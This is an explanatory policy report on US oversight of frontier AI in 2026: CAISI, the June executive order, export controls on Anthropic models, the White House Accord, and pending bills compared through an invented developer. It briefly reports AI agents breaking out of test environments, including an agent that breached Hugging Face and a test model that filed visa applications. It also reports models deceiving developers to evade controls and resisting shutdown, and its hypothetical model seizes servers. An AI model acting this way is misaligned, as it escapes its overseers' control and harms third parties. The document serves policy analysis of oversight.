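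By 20 July Fall had resigned too. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. In its public statement at his appointment, however, the department referred to the "scientific leadership" he would bring, and in the part MeriTalk printed it did not call the role temporary.

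Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Bennet reported that Raman had spent weeks looking at candidates and that Commerce expected to name a permanent director soon. As of 8 November, it had not, and Raman was still doing both jobs, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

### Money and staff

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation alone.

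Congress had allowed the institute up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, so the regular budget has barely changed. Meanwhile, CAISI's work has expanded to include foreign models, more developers and classified testing. When the loan runs out, the centre will have to replace a third of its current annual funding or cut spending.

The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The difference depends mostly on whether the loan is counted. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

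CAISI is small, but Transformer described its technical staff as widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. They still need secure computers and specialists in several dangerous subjects, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, considers present government capacity insufficient for extreme risks. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities.

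### Continuity or a sidelined office?

At the House hearing in January 2026, Jay Obernolte said that the institute and CAISI had "many of the same functions", MeriTalk reported. He wanted CAISI's evaluations to help the regulators of individual industries, such as medicine or transport. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted the centre to carry on something narrower, the "legacy work around standards".

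The record since 2025 supports what Obernolte said about the staff's work. They test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, call on experts from other agencies and work with the British, much as they did in 2024. Paul Christiano still leads on AI safety. Two unnamed people who know CAISI's current role told Transformer that its testing and research had continued as before.

Transformer judged in July 2026 that the administration had kept CAISI but "sidelined" it. The site's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also finances work on AI safety, which may incline the site to favour a stronger centre. Transformer based its judgement on the centre's apparent lack of influence. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But Transformer found little sign that these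 evaluations affected that decision or the government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The same article points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is easier to check than the account of White House discussions, but it doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. Developers choose what to publish, and CAISI may have reported findings to them that were too sensitive to make public.

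Official documents from the summer are consistent with this account. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV reported that the named participants included Commerce and Homeland Security but not CAISI. According to the Journal, a June national security memorandum also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had made the centre the main contact for developers. Obernolte and Kratsios gave their views in January, before Burns was dismissed, publications were halted and the centre was left out of these documents.

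OpenAI, which has given CAISI access to its models since 2024, wants the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with companies. The company also has a stake in the outcome, since it already knows CAISI and the alternative was a larger role for national security officials, who might be more willing to delay a release.

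By October the dispute had moved from CAISI's influence to its chain of command. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

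In November, two unnamed former officials described a less formal arrangement to the Associated Press, saying the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Raman is the acting director, but it is unclear how much of the centre's work he directs.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. That would address Transformer's complaint about influence, but it would do little to make more of CAISI's work public. According to the Journal's sources, one of the two White House officials reportedly in charge told CAISI to stop publishing. The other wants it to concentrate on standards.

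## How does the federal government review a new frontier model now?

Since June 2026, the federal government has had two ways of examining frontier models. CAISI tests them under its own agreements with developers. The Treasury and the cyber agencies lead a second process, which the White House has built around Executive Order 14409.

Plans for the executive order followed Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos model in April, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. In late May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing, then abruptly postponed it. Tech Policy Press reported that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the May draft.

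### What the June order provides

The order's review process covers only the dangers from a model's hacking abilities. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold. The director of the NSA sets that threshold with the help of a classified benchmarking process, and the order's text on the White House website gives no figure for it. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process, though CAISI could still test it for biological risks.

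Biden's order instead set its threshold by computing power. A developer could work out for itself whether a training run would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but that number was a poor guide to what the finished model could do. A capability threshold can cover a small model that is good at hacking and exclude a large one that isn't, but a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered until the government tells it.

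The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult Commerce when they design the process. But Commerce is not among those the NSA director must consult when setting the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted. It also doesn't name the official who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Take Marlow again, the invented company that plans to release Marlow 5 on 1 March. Suppose it wants to let some banks and security firms use the model from 1 February, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public gets it. Under the order, the review would go like this:

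1. Marlow asks the government whether its unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, Marlow can give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and security firms get it, so from 2 January at the earliest.
3. Marlow and the government together choose which "trusted partners" get the model early.
4. The partners receive it on 1 February and the public on 1 March.

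The order's window is up to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Axios described it as up to 30 days before public release, which may come weeks later. Because 30 days is a maximum, Marlow could offer three. The order sets no deadline for the agencies to give Marlow their findings and doesn't specify what should happen after a bad result.

Early access has a defensive purpose. The order directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also created the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that opened on 14 July as Gold Eagle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists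 protecting government networks as the first measure.

Marlow may decline at every step, since the order's section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. But that limit applies only to that section, and another clause, common in executive orders, preserves the authority departments already have by law. Commerce has a good deal of it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Marlow couldn't sue under it if officials kept the model for 40 days or leaked its secrets.

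Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction and liked that it was voluntary. But he thought the criteria for choosing models and trusted partners were too vague, and warned that this could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

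### The framework of 3 August

The order allowed 60 days to design the framework, which ended on Saturday 1 August. The White House announced the following Monday that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

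The announcement therefore added little to what the order had already made public. Outsiders couldn't tell how the agencies would run their tests, what they might do with the results, or whether a developer that joined could later withdraw. Secrecy makes sense for the test tasks, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines or to the procedure for handling disagreements.

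CAISI's part in the framework is also unclear. Transformer wrote in July that the centre would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion. The order gives it no such role, but it lets the lead agencies work with others "as appropriate", so they could ask CAISI's staff to run tests.

### How Commerce blocked Mythos and Fable

The administration has used export controls at least once to stop access to a frontier model. These controls require anyone sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad to get the government's permission first. They can also apply when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

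The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its general power to impose such controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had drafted the reporting rule that never took effect, administers them. Congress exempted this work from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, so the bureau doesn't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. It can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence.

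Transformer gives the fullest account of the controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, drawing partly on reporting by Politico. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos a few days before it went offline. Seven officials took part in discussions of the White House's first response, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Bureau of Industry and Security head Jeffrey Kessler and three White House officials. Commerce made the formal decision to block the models.

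The controls proved temporary. On the Monday after that first response, Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for lighter demands on the industry.

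Accounts differ on who was in charge. Transformer describes the block as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, several business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. Lutnick, whose department made the decision, seems to have mattered less. Neither Wiles nor Sacks is on Politico's list, though one of Wiles's deputies is. The two accounts may cover different stages, since Politico's list concerns the first response and Transformer was writing about the whole affair.

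The Treasury and the cyber director also quarrelled. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, according to Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Axios's sources said the latest dispute with Anthropic had worsened the quarrel. The White House replied that both men were working closely together.

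CAISI's tests and Fall's advice apparently had little effect on the outcome. The administration's motive is less clear. Londoño's warning about companies in conflict with the government fits Anthropic well, and officials had recently removed Collin Burns from CAISI, reportedly because he used to work at Anthropic. But worry about the model's hacking ability is also a plausible motive, and two of the most senior people involved wanted to restore Anthropic's access.

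Whether the government could do this again depends partly on which regulation Commerce used, and Transformer doesn't identify it. Sending a model's weights to another country is plainly an export. But when customers abroad use software that stays on an American server, Commerce has traditionally not treated it as an export, so a control on that use would be easier to challenge. A control on sharing the technology with foreign nationals would have a stronger legal basis. It could also disrupt the developer's own work, because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers.

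### GPT-5.6 and the informal veto

Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and that CAISI had a marginal part in both decisions. It does not name the officials who made the decisions or any law that allowed them to do so.

The June order gives no one the power to delay or approve a release, so it can't have been the legal basis for the delay. Officials may have used another power or just asked OpenAI to wait. If OpenAI agreed to such a request, the delay was legally voluntary, and "approval" meant that officials no longer objected.

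An informal request can have much the same effect as a veto. Suppose officials ask Marlow to hold Marlow 5 back for another month. Marlow can refuse without penalty under the June order, but its lawyers know that Commerce could send a letter the next morning requiring a licence for foreign users. If Marlow couldn't separate those users from Americans in time, it would have to take the model offline for everyone. Waiting a month would do Marlow less harm, so it agrees, and Commerce never has to send the letter.

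An informal request lets officials who are worried about a model act within days, without new legislation, and reverse themselves just as quickly if they were wrong. A licensing agency would probably be slower, but it would normally have to publish its criteria, keep to a deadline, give reasons and allow an appeal. Marlow would get none of these protections with an informal request, and the public might never learn of it.

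The threat works better against some developers than others. Export rules largely exempt software its owner has already published, so Commerce has much less power over a model once anyone can download it. The department also has no obvious way to use these rules against a model a company offers only to Americans.

### The White House Accord

By September the administration was emphasising the companies' own controls. On the 29th, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

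The one-page Accord sets out four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, which CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Task | Date agreed in December |
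|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; stop them from hacking or getting into systems unexpectedly | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix them if they don't | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
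| Board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor, and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord covers more dangers than the June order, since it includes biology, chemistry and models that escape their makers' control, but it gives the government much less to do. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and CNA's account of the December meeting mentions no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against.

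The signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring warn could cause antitrust trouble. Competitors who agree on how to make a product safer may also be agreeing on how fast to release it. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair and three vice chairs all come from outside the Commerce Department. The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a defence under secretary; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

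The members also include Vice President JD Vance and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Officials from the NSA and the health department are also members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise from outside government. These details come from a copy of the charter that Politico obtained and the Croatian news outlet N1 described in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

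Under the charter, the Force must propose ways for government and industry to prepare for and respond to AI threats. It covers finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply. It must also write a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The charter also has the Force consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

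*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the Accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the Force's leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

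No law backed that warning. The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but some of its members have legal powers in their own jobs. The FTC, for example, has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as those in a privacy policy, as deception. Ferguson could try the same approach with a company that signed the Accord and never hired an auditor, although the promise's wording would matter a great deal in court.

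### The case for self-policing

Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order opens with the reasoning behind this preference, attributing American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to hold the industry back with "overly burdensome regulation".

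Clayton argues that being slow is itself dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, because falling behind would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he expects oversight to develop through discussion and compares it to finance, where companies worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the SEC.

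In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor described how self-policing might work. He said companies know their products best and should test them before release. Independent auditors could report problems to the board, and existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility would give companies a reason to listen. Officials could still check the companies' claims and pursue enforcement. He said, "We're not just going to sit around" and wait for companies to report that they have done their work. He also thought slowing down would not help because other countries would carry on.

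Much of this is sensible. No agency could write detailed rules for models that change every few months without a lot of help from their developers, and a company that fears an expensive lawsuit has good reason to be careful. But the comparison with finance leaves out the powers Congress gave bank regulators, who discuss risk models with banks but can also inspect their books, order changes and impose penalties. Liability is weak in a different way, because courts usually act after someone has been harmed. And if Kupor wants officials to verify a company's claims over its objections, they will need a legal right to see the evidence, which the Accord doesn't provide.

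Critics in Congress focus on what happens if a company doesn't cooperate or the administration loses interest. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who drafted the June bill with Jay Obernolte, said the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, questioned whether it would provide real protection or serve as a public relations exercise. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

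Biden obtained safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, and three years later the White House was asking for another set. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord only suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Trump calls it "morally binding", and El Cronista reports that he has ruled out federal regulation even though some in the industry have asked for it. Several states have adopted binding requirements on transparency and incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits.

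Commerce did stop access to Mythos and Fable, so critics go too far when they claim that nothing is enforceable. Their argument that the process won't last is more convincing. Trump or a successor could revoke the June order in a day, and the companies could abandon the Accord without legally breaching it. The Force's charter expires after 120 days unless Wiles extends it or transfers its work to an agency. If the process ended, the government could still block a model under the Export Control Reform Act, but there would be no agreed process for testing it first.

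## What powers would the bills before Congress give such a body?

Congress could give the review of frontier models a firmer legal basis than an executive order can. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues for a statute, citing the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Officials used powers that Congress had not written with AI models in mind, and Anthropic got no due process. Bullock expects more decisions like this if Congress does nothing.

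The weakest bills before Congress would only write CAISI into law. Others would let officials keep a model from being released, shut it down or stop companies from developing more capable ones.

### Voluntary testing

In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and kept its standards and tests voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that summer, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do much the same for CAISI and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

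Voluntary testing makes it easier for companies to cooperate, and it doesn't reduce the United States' lead over China, because testers can't delay a release without the company's consent.

But the company with the most to hide can decline. In October, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, made a broader argument, citing "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. If Marlow, the invented company, spends two extra months on safety work, it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so even a careful developer has a reason to cut its tests short. A rule that applied to both companies would remove that disadvantage.

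Some developers also say they want a law. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. A developer can sincerely support mandatory disclosure and still oppose a government veto, so this support doesn't settle how strong the law should be.

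### Disclosure, incident reports and licensed audits

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would turn CAISI into something closer to a regulator. The centre would stay in the Commerce Department but leave NIST, Bullock writes. It would keep its voluntary work and also run a set of binding duties, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes:

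- A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides when to use or release a model.
- With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a report on its intended uses, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them.
- If a critical safety incident occurs, the developer tells CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.
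- Large developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a licence from CAISI. The auditor checks that the company follows its framework and judges whether the framework is good enough.

The audits would start within a year of the law's passage and repeat every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The forum notes that much of this closely follows laws in California, New York and Illinois.

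Bullock thinks the federal version would achieve more than the state laws, because Commerce could set a minimum quality for the documents, which California can't do. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Bullock also wants federal officials to start gaining experience now, since nobody can build a competent regulator in the middle of an emergency.

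None of these duties requires a model to achieve a particular test result. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a shorter, tougher bill that drops the draft's sections on subjects such as worker training and research. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

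The FRONTIER Act also closes a gap in the June draft, which exempted developers with little revenue even if they had raised billions from investors. Under the act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish reports and disclose incidents. Larger developers must also publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and join a federal register. The largest, roughly five companies, must also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessments.

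The deadline for reporting incidents would fall to 72 hours. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to report that a model had deceived it to get around its controls, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

A new under secretary of commerce would run the system, but the July text provides no money for the office and gives the under secretary no power to demand documents. If Marlow submitted a two-page incident report and withheld its log files, the office could not subpoena them. The bill also omits the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, although an employee may be the only other person who knows what the logs contain.

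In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside the system where its developer is testing it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) connects the request with the Hugging Face breach.

Supporters of this approach say it can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes licensed auditing, says in an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He prefers competing verifiers under government oversight to detailed rules fixed in statute. Disclosure also delays a release only for as long as it takes to write the documents.

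Auditors could be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they audit. Bullock expects this under the Illinois law, which lets developers pay their auditors but creates no licensing system, so auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under the June draft, CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

Bullock is less satisfied with what happens after an honest audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the draft doesn't clearly oblige the developer to improve safety measures that the auditor finds inadequate. Trahan's office has shown some willingness to fix this.

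### Government review before release

Two bills would make government testing compulsory. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. It would require developers to submit systems above a threshold of computing power to a new Energy Department programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

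The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would have the NSA test AI models and the Commerce Department write the regulations. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

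Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The argument is most convincing for weapons. A private tester can find that a model explains a step in making a nerve agent, but someone with access to intelligence can better judge whether a hostile group is stuck on that step.

Opponents of compulsory review worry about delay, particularly with China close behind. By CAISI's estimates for GLM-5.2, the American lead in released models was four to six months in July, so a full 60-day review would take up a third to a half of that lead.

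The actual loss would probably be smaller. If every American release moved back by 60 days, the lead would shrink by 60 days once, not again with each new model. Developers could keep training the next model during the review, and part of the review would overlap with their own safety tests. Updates are a bigger problem, because a company that substantially modified its model every two months could spend most of the year waiting for the NSA.

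### Approval, monitors and pauses

Cantwell's six-part framework of 7 October 2026 comes closer to setting a general condition for release. NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and government and independent experts would test those systems continuously. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her list of dangers includes agents that escape from secure test environments. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for emergencies.

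These are principles, not a bill, so Congress would still have to decide who may refuse a release and how a developer could appeal. But under the principles, Marlow could not release Marlow 5 until an auditor confirmed that it had met NIST's standards, which are not binding now.

If a model needs approval before release, the company that built it must show that it is safe enough before anyone gets hurt. Using this power would also take many skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

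A review before release would still have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for a law requiring every AI company to have "truly independent monitors" inside it, who would evaluate and report risks. On 3 December he announced the MONITOR Act, which his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes as regulating the most advanced and dangerous AI development.

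A monitor inside the company could see training runs and internal use that an outside reviewer would miss. Capture is a risk here too, since someone who works beside the engineers for a year may start to share their view of what is safe. A monitor who can only write reports also depends on others to act on them.

Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was set up to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

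The case for a pause is that some dangers may arise during training or inside the company, before any reviewer sees the model. The main objection is again that Chinese developers would not have to stop. The definition also needs care, because if a system had to meet only one of the criteria, the ban might cover coding tools that already help AI researchers work faster.

### Emergency shutdown

An emergency power lets an official stop a particular model when something has gone badly wrong or is about to, without restricting ordinary releases.

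The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. The company could get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the White House would have had to follow this procedure to block Fable 5 on those grounds.

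The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and after an incident the department could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials.

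Lieu and Moran were responding to the Hugging Face breach, but their bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that, to be covered, an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The agent that attacked Hugging Face started inside a test and ran on an unreleased model.

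Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds are again 50 people or $1 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a court order would protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened to it in June, but a model could keep copying itself across the internet during the time a hearing takes.

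Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would combine emergency power with the duties in the middle of the range. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and are still collecting comments before they finish the text. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under a different proposal with the same name, from Senator Mark Warner, NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

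A shutdown power is easier to defend than routine licensing because officials would seldom use it, but they can use it only if someone tells them about the danger. The FRONTIER Act requires the IVOs of the largest companies to alert Commerce within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers don't need an IVO, so Commerce would depend on those developers' own incident reports.

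The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | Host | Covers | Trigger and deadline | Penalty or consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, outside NIST but within Commerce | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Report with each release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million a day; court injunctions | Draft, June 2026 |
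| FRONTIER Act, July text | New under secretary in Commerce | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties for larger developers | Report with each release; incidents within 72 hours; emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce for rules, NSA for reviews | Foundation models covered by the rules | Release or substantial modification; 30 days, plus 30 | Release generally waits until the developer follows NSA advice | Introduced 10 November 2026 |
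| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Systems above a computing threshold | Testing before release | No release without testing | Introduced 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New federal agency | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Pause lasts until the agency exists | Ban on release | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned $500 million the year before | Incidents within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
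| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, through a federal court | The most powerful models | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours | Suspension by court order | Circulating by October 2026 |

For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of $1 million a day comes to about 7% of revenue over a full year, which some companies might treat as a cost of doing business. A fine of $20 million a day would exceed the company's entire revenue over the same period.

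### Marlow 5 under three bills

Suppose that Marlow, one of the largest developers, spent more than $100 million on training and wants to release Marlow 5 on 1 March. In January the model took over a server in eleven of forty test runs, and in May an agent built on it will break into a supplier's system.

**FRONTIER Act.** Marlow already has a public framework and a licensed IVO. By 1 March, it publishes its report on the model, including its risk assessment, and goes ahead with the release. The January result is worrying, but it doesn't show that 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are imminent, so the IVO has no duty to alert Commerce. In May, Marlow has 72 hours to report that it lost control of the agent. The Commerce Secretary probably can't suspend the model over one break-in at a supplier.

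**American AI Security Act.** Marlow gives the NSA access on 2 January. If the agency uses its extension, it has until 3 March, and the release is delayed by at least two days. The NSA recommends that Marlow block requests to break into networks, and Marlow must do so before release. After the May break-in, Marlow retrains the model to stop its agents from leaving the systems they are working on. If that counts as a substantial modification, the safer version needs another review, and customers could have to keep using the old one for up to 60 days.

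**AI Kill Switch Act.** The bill would not delay the release, provided Marlow can shut the model down. In May, Marlow may have 15 days to report the incident to Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown if it was serious enough. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's revenue test is based on what the system earned in the previous year. Marlow 5 did not exist then, so the bill might not cover it until the following year, unless the department treats it as a new version of an older system.

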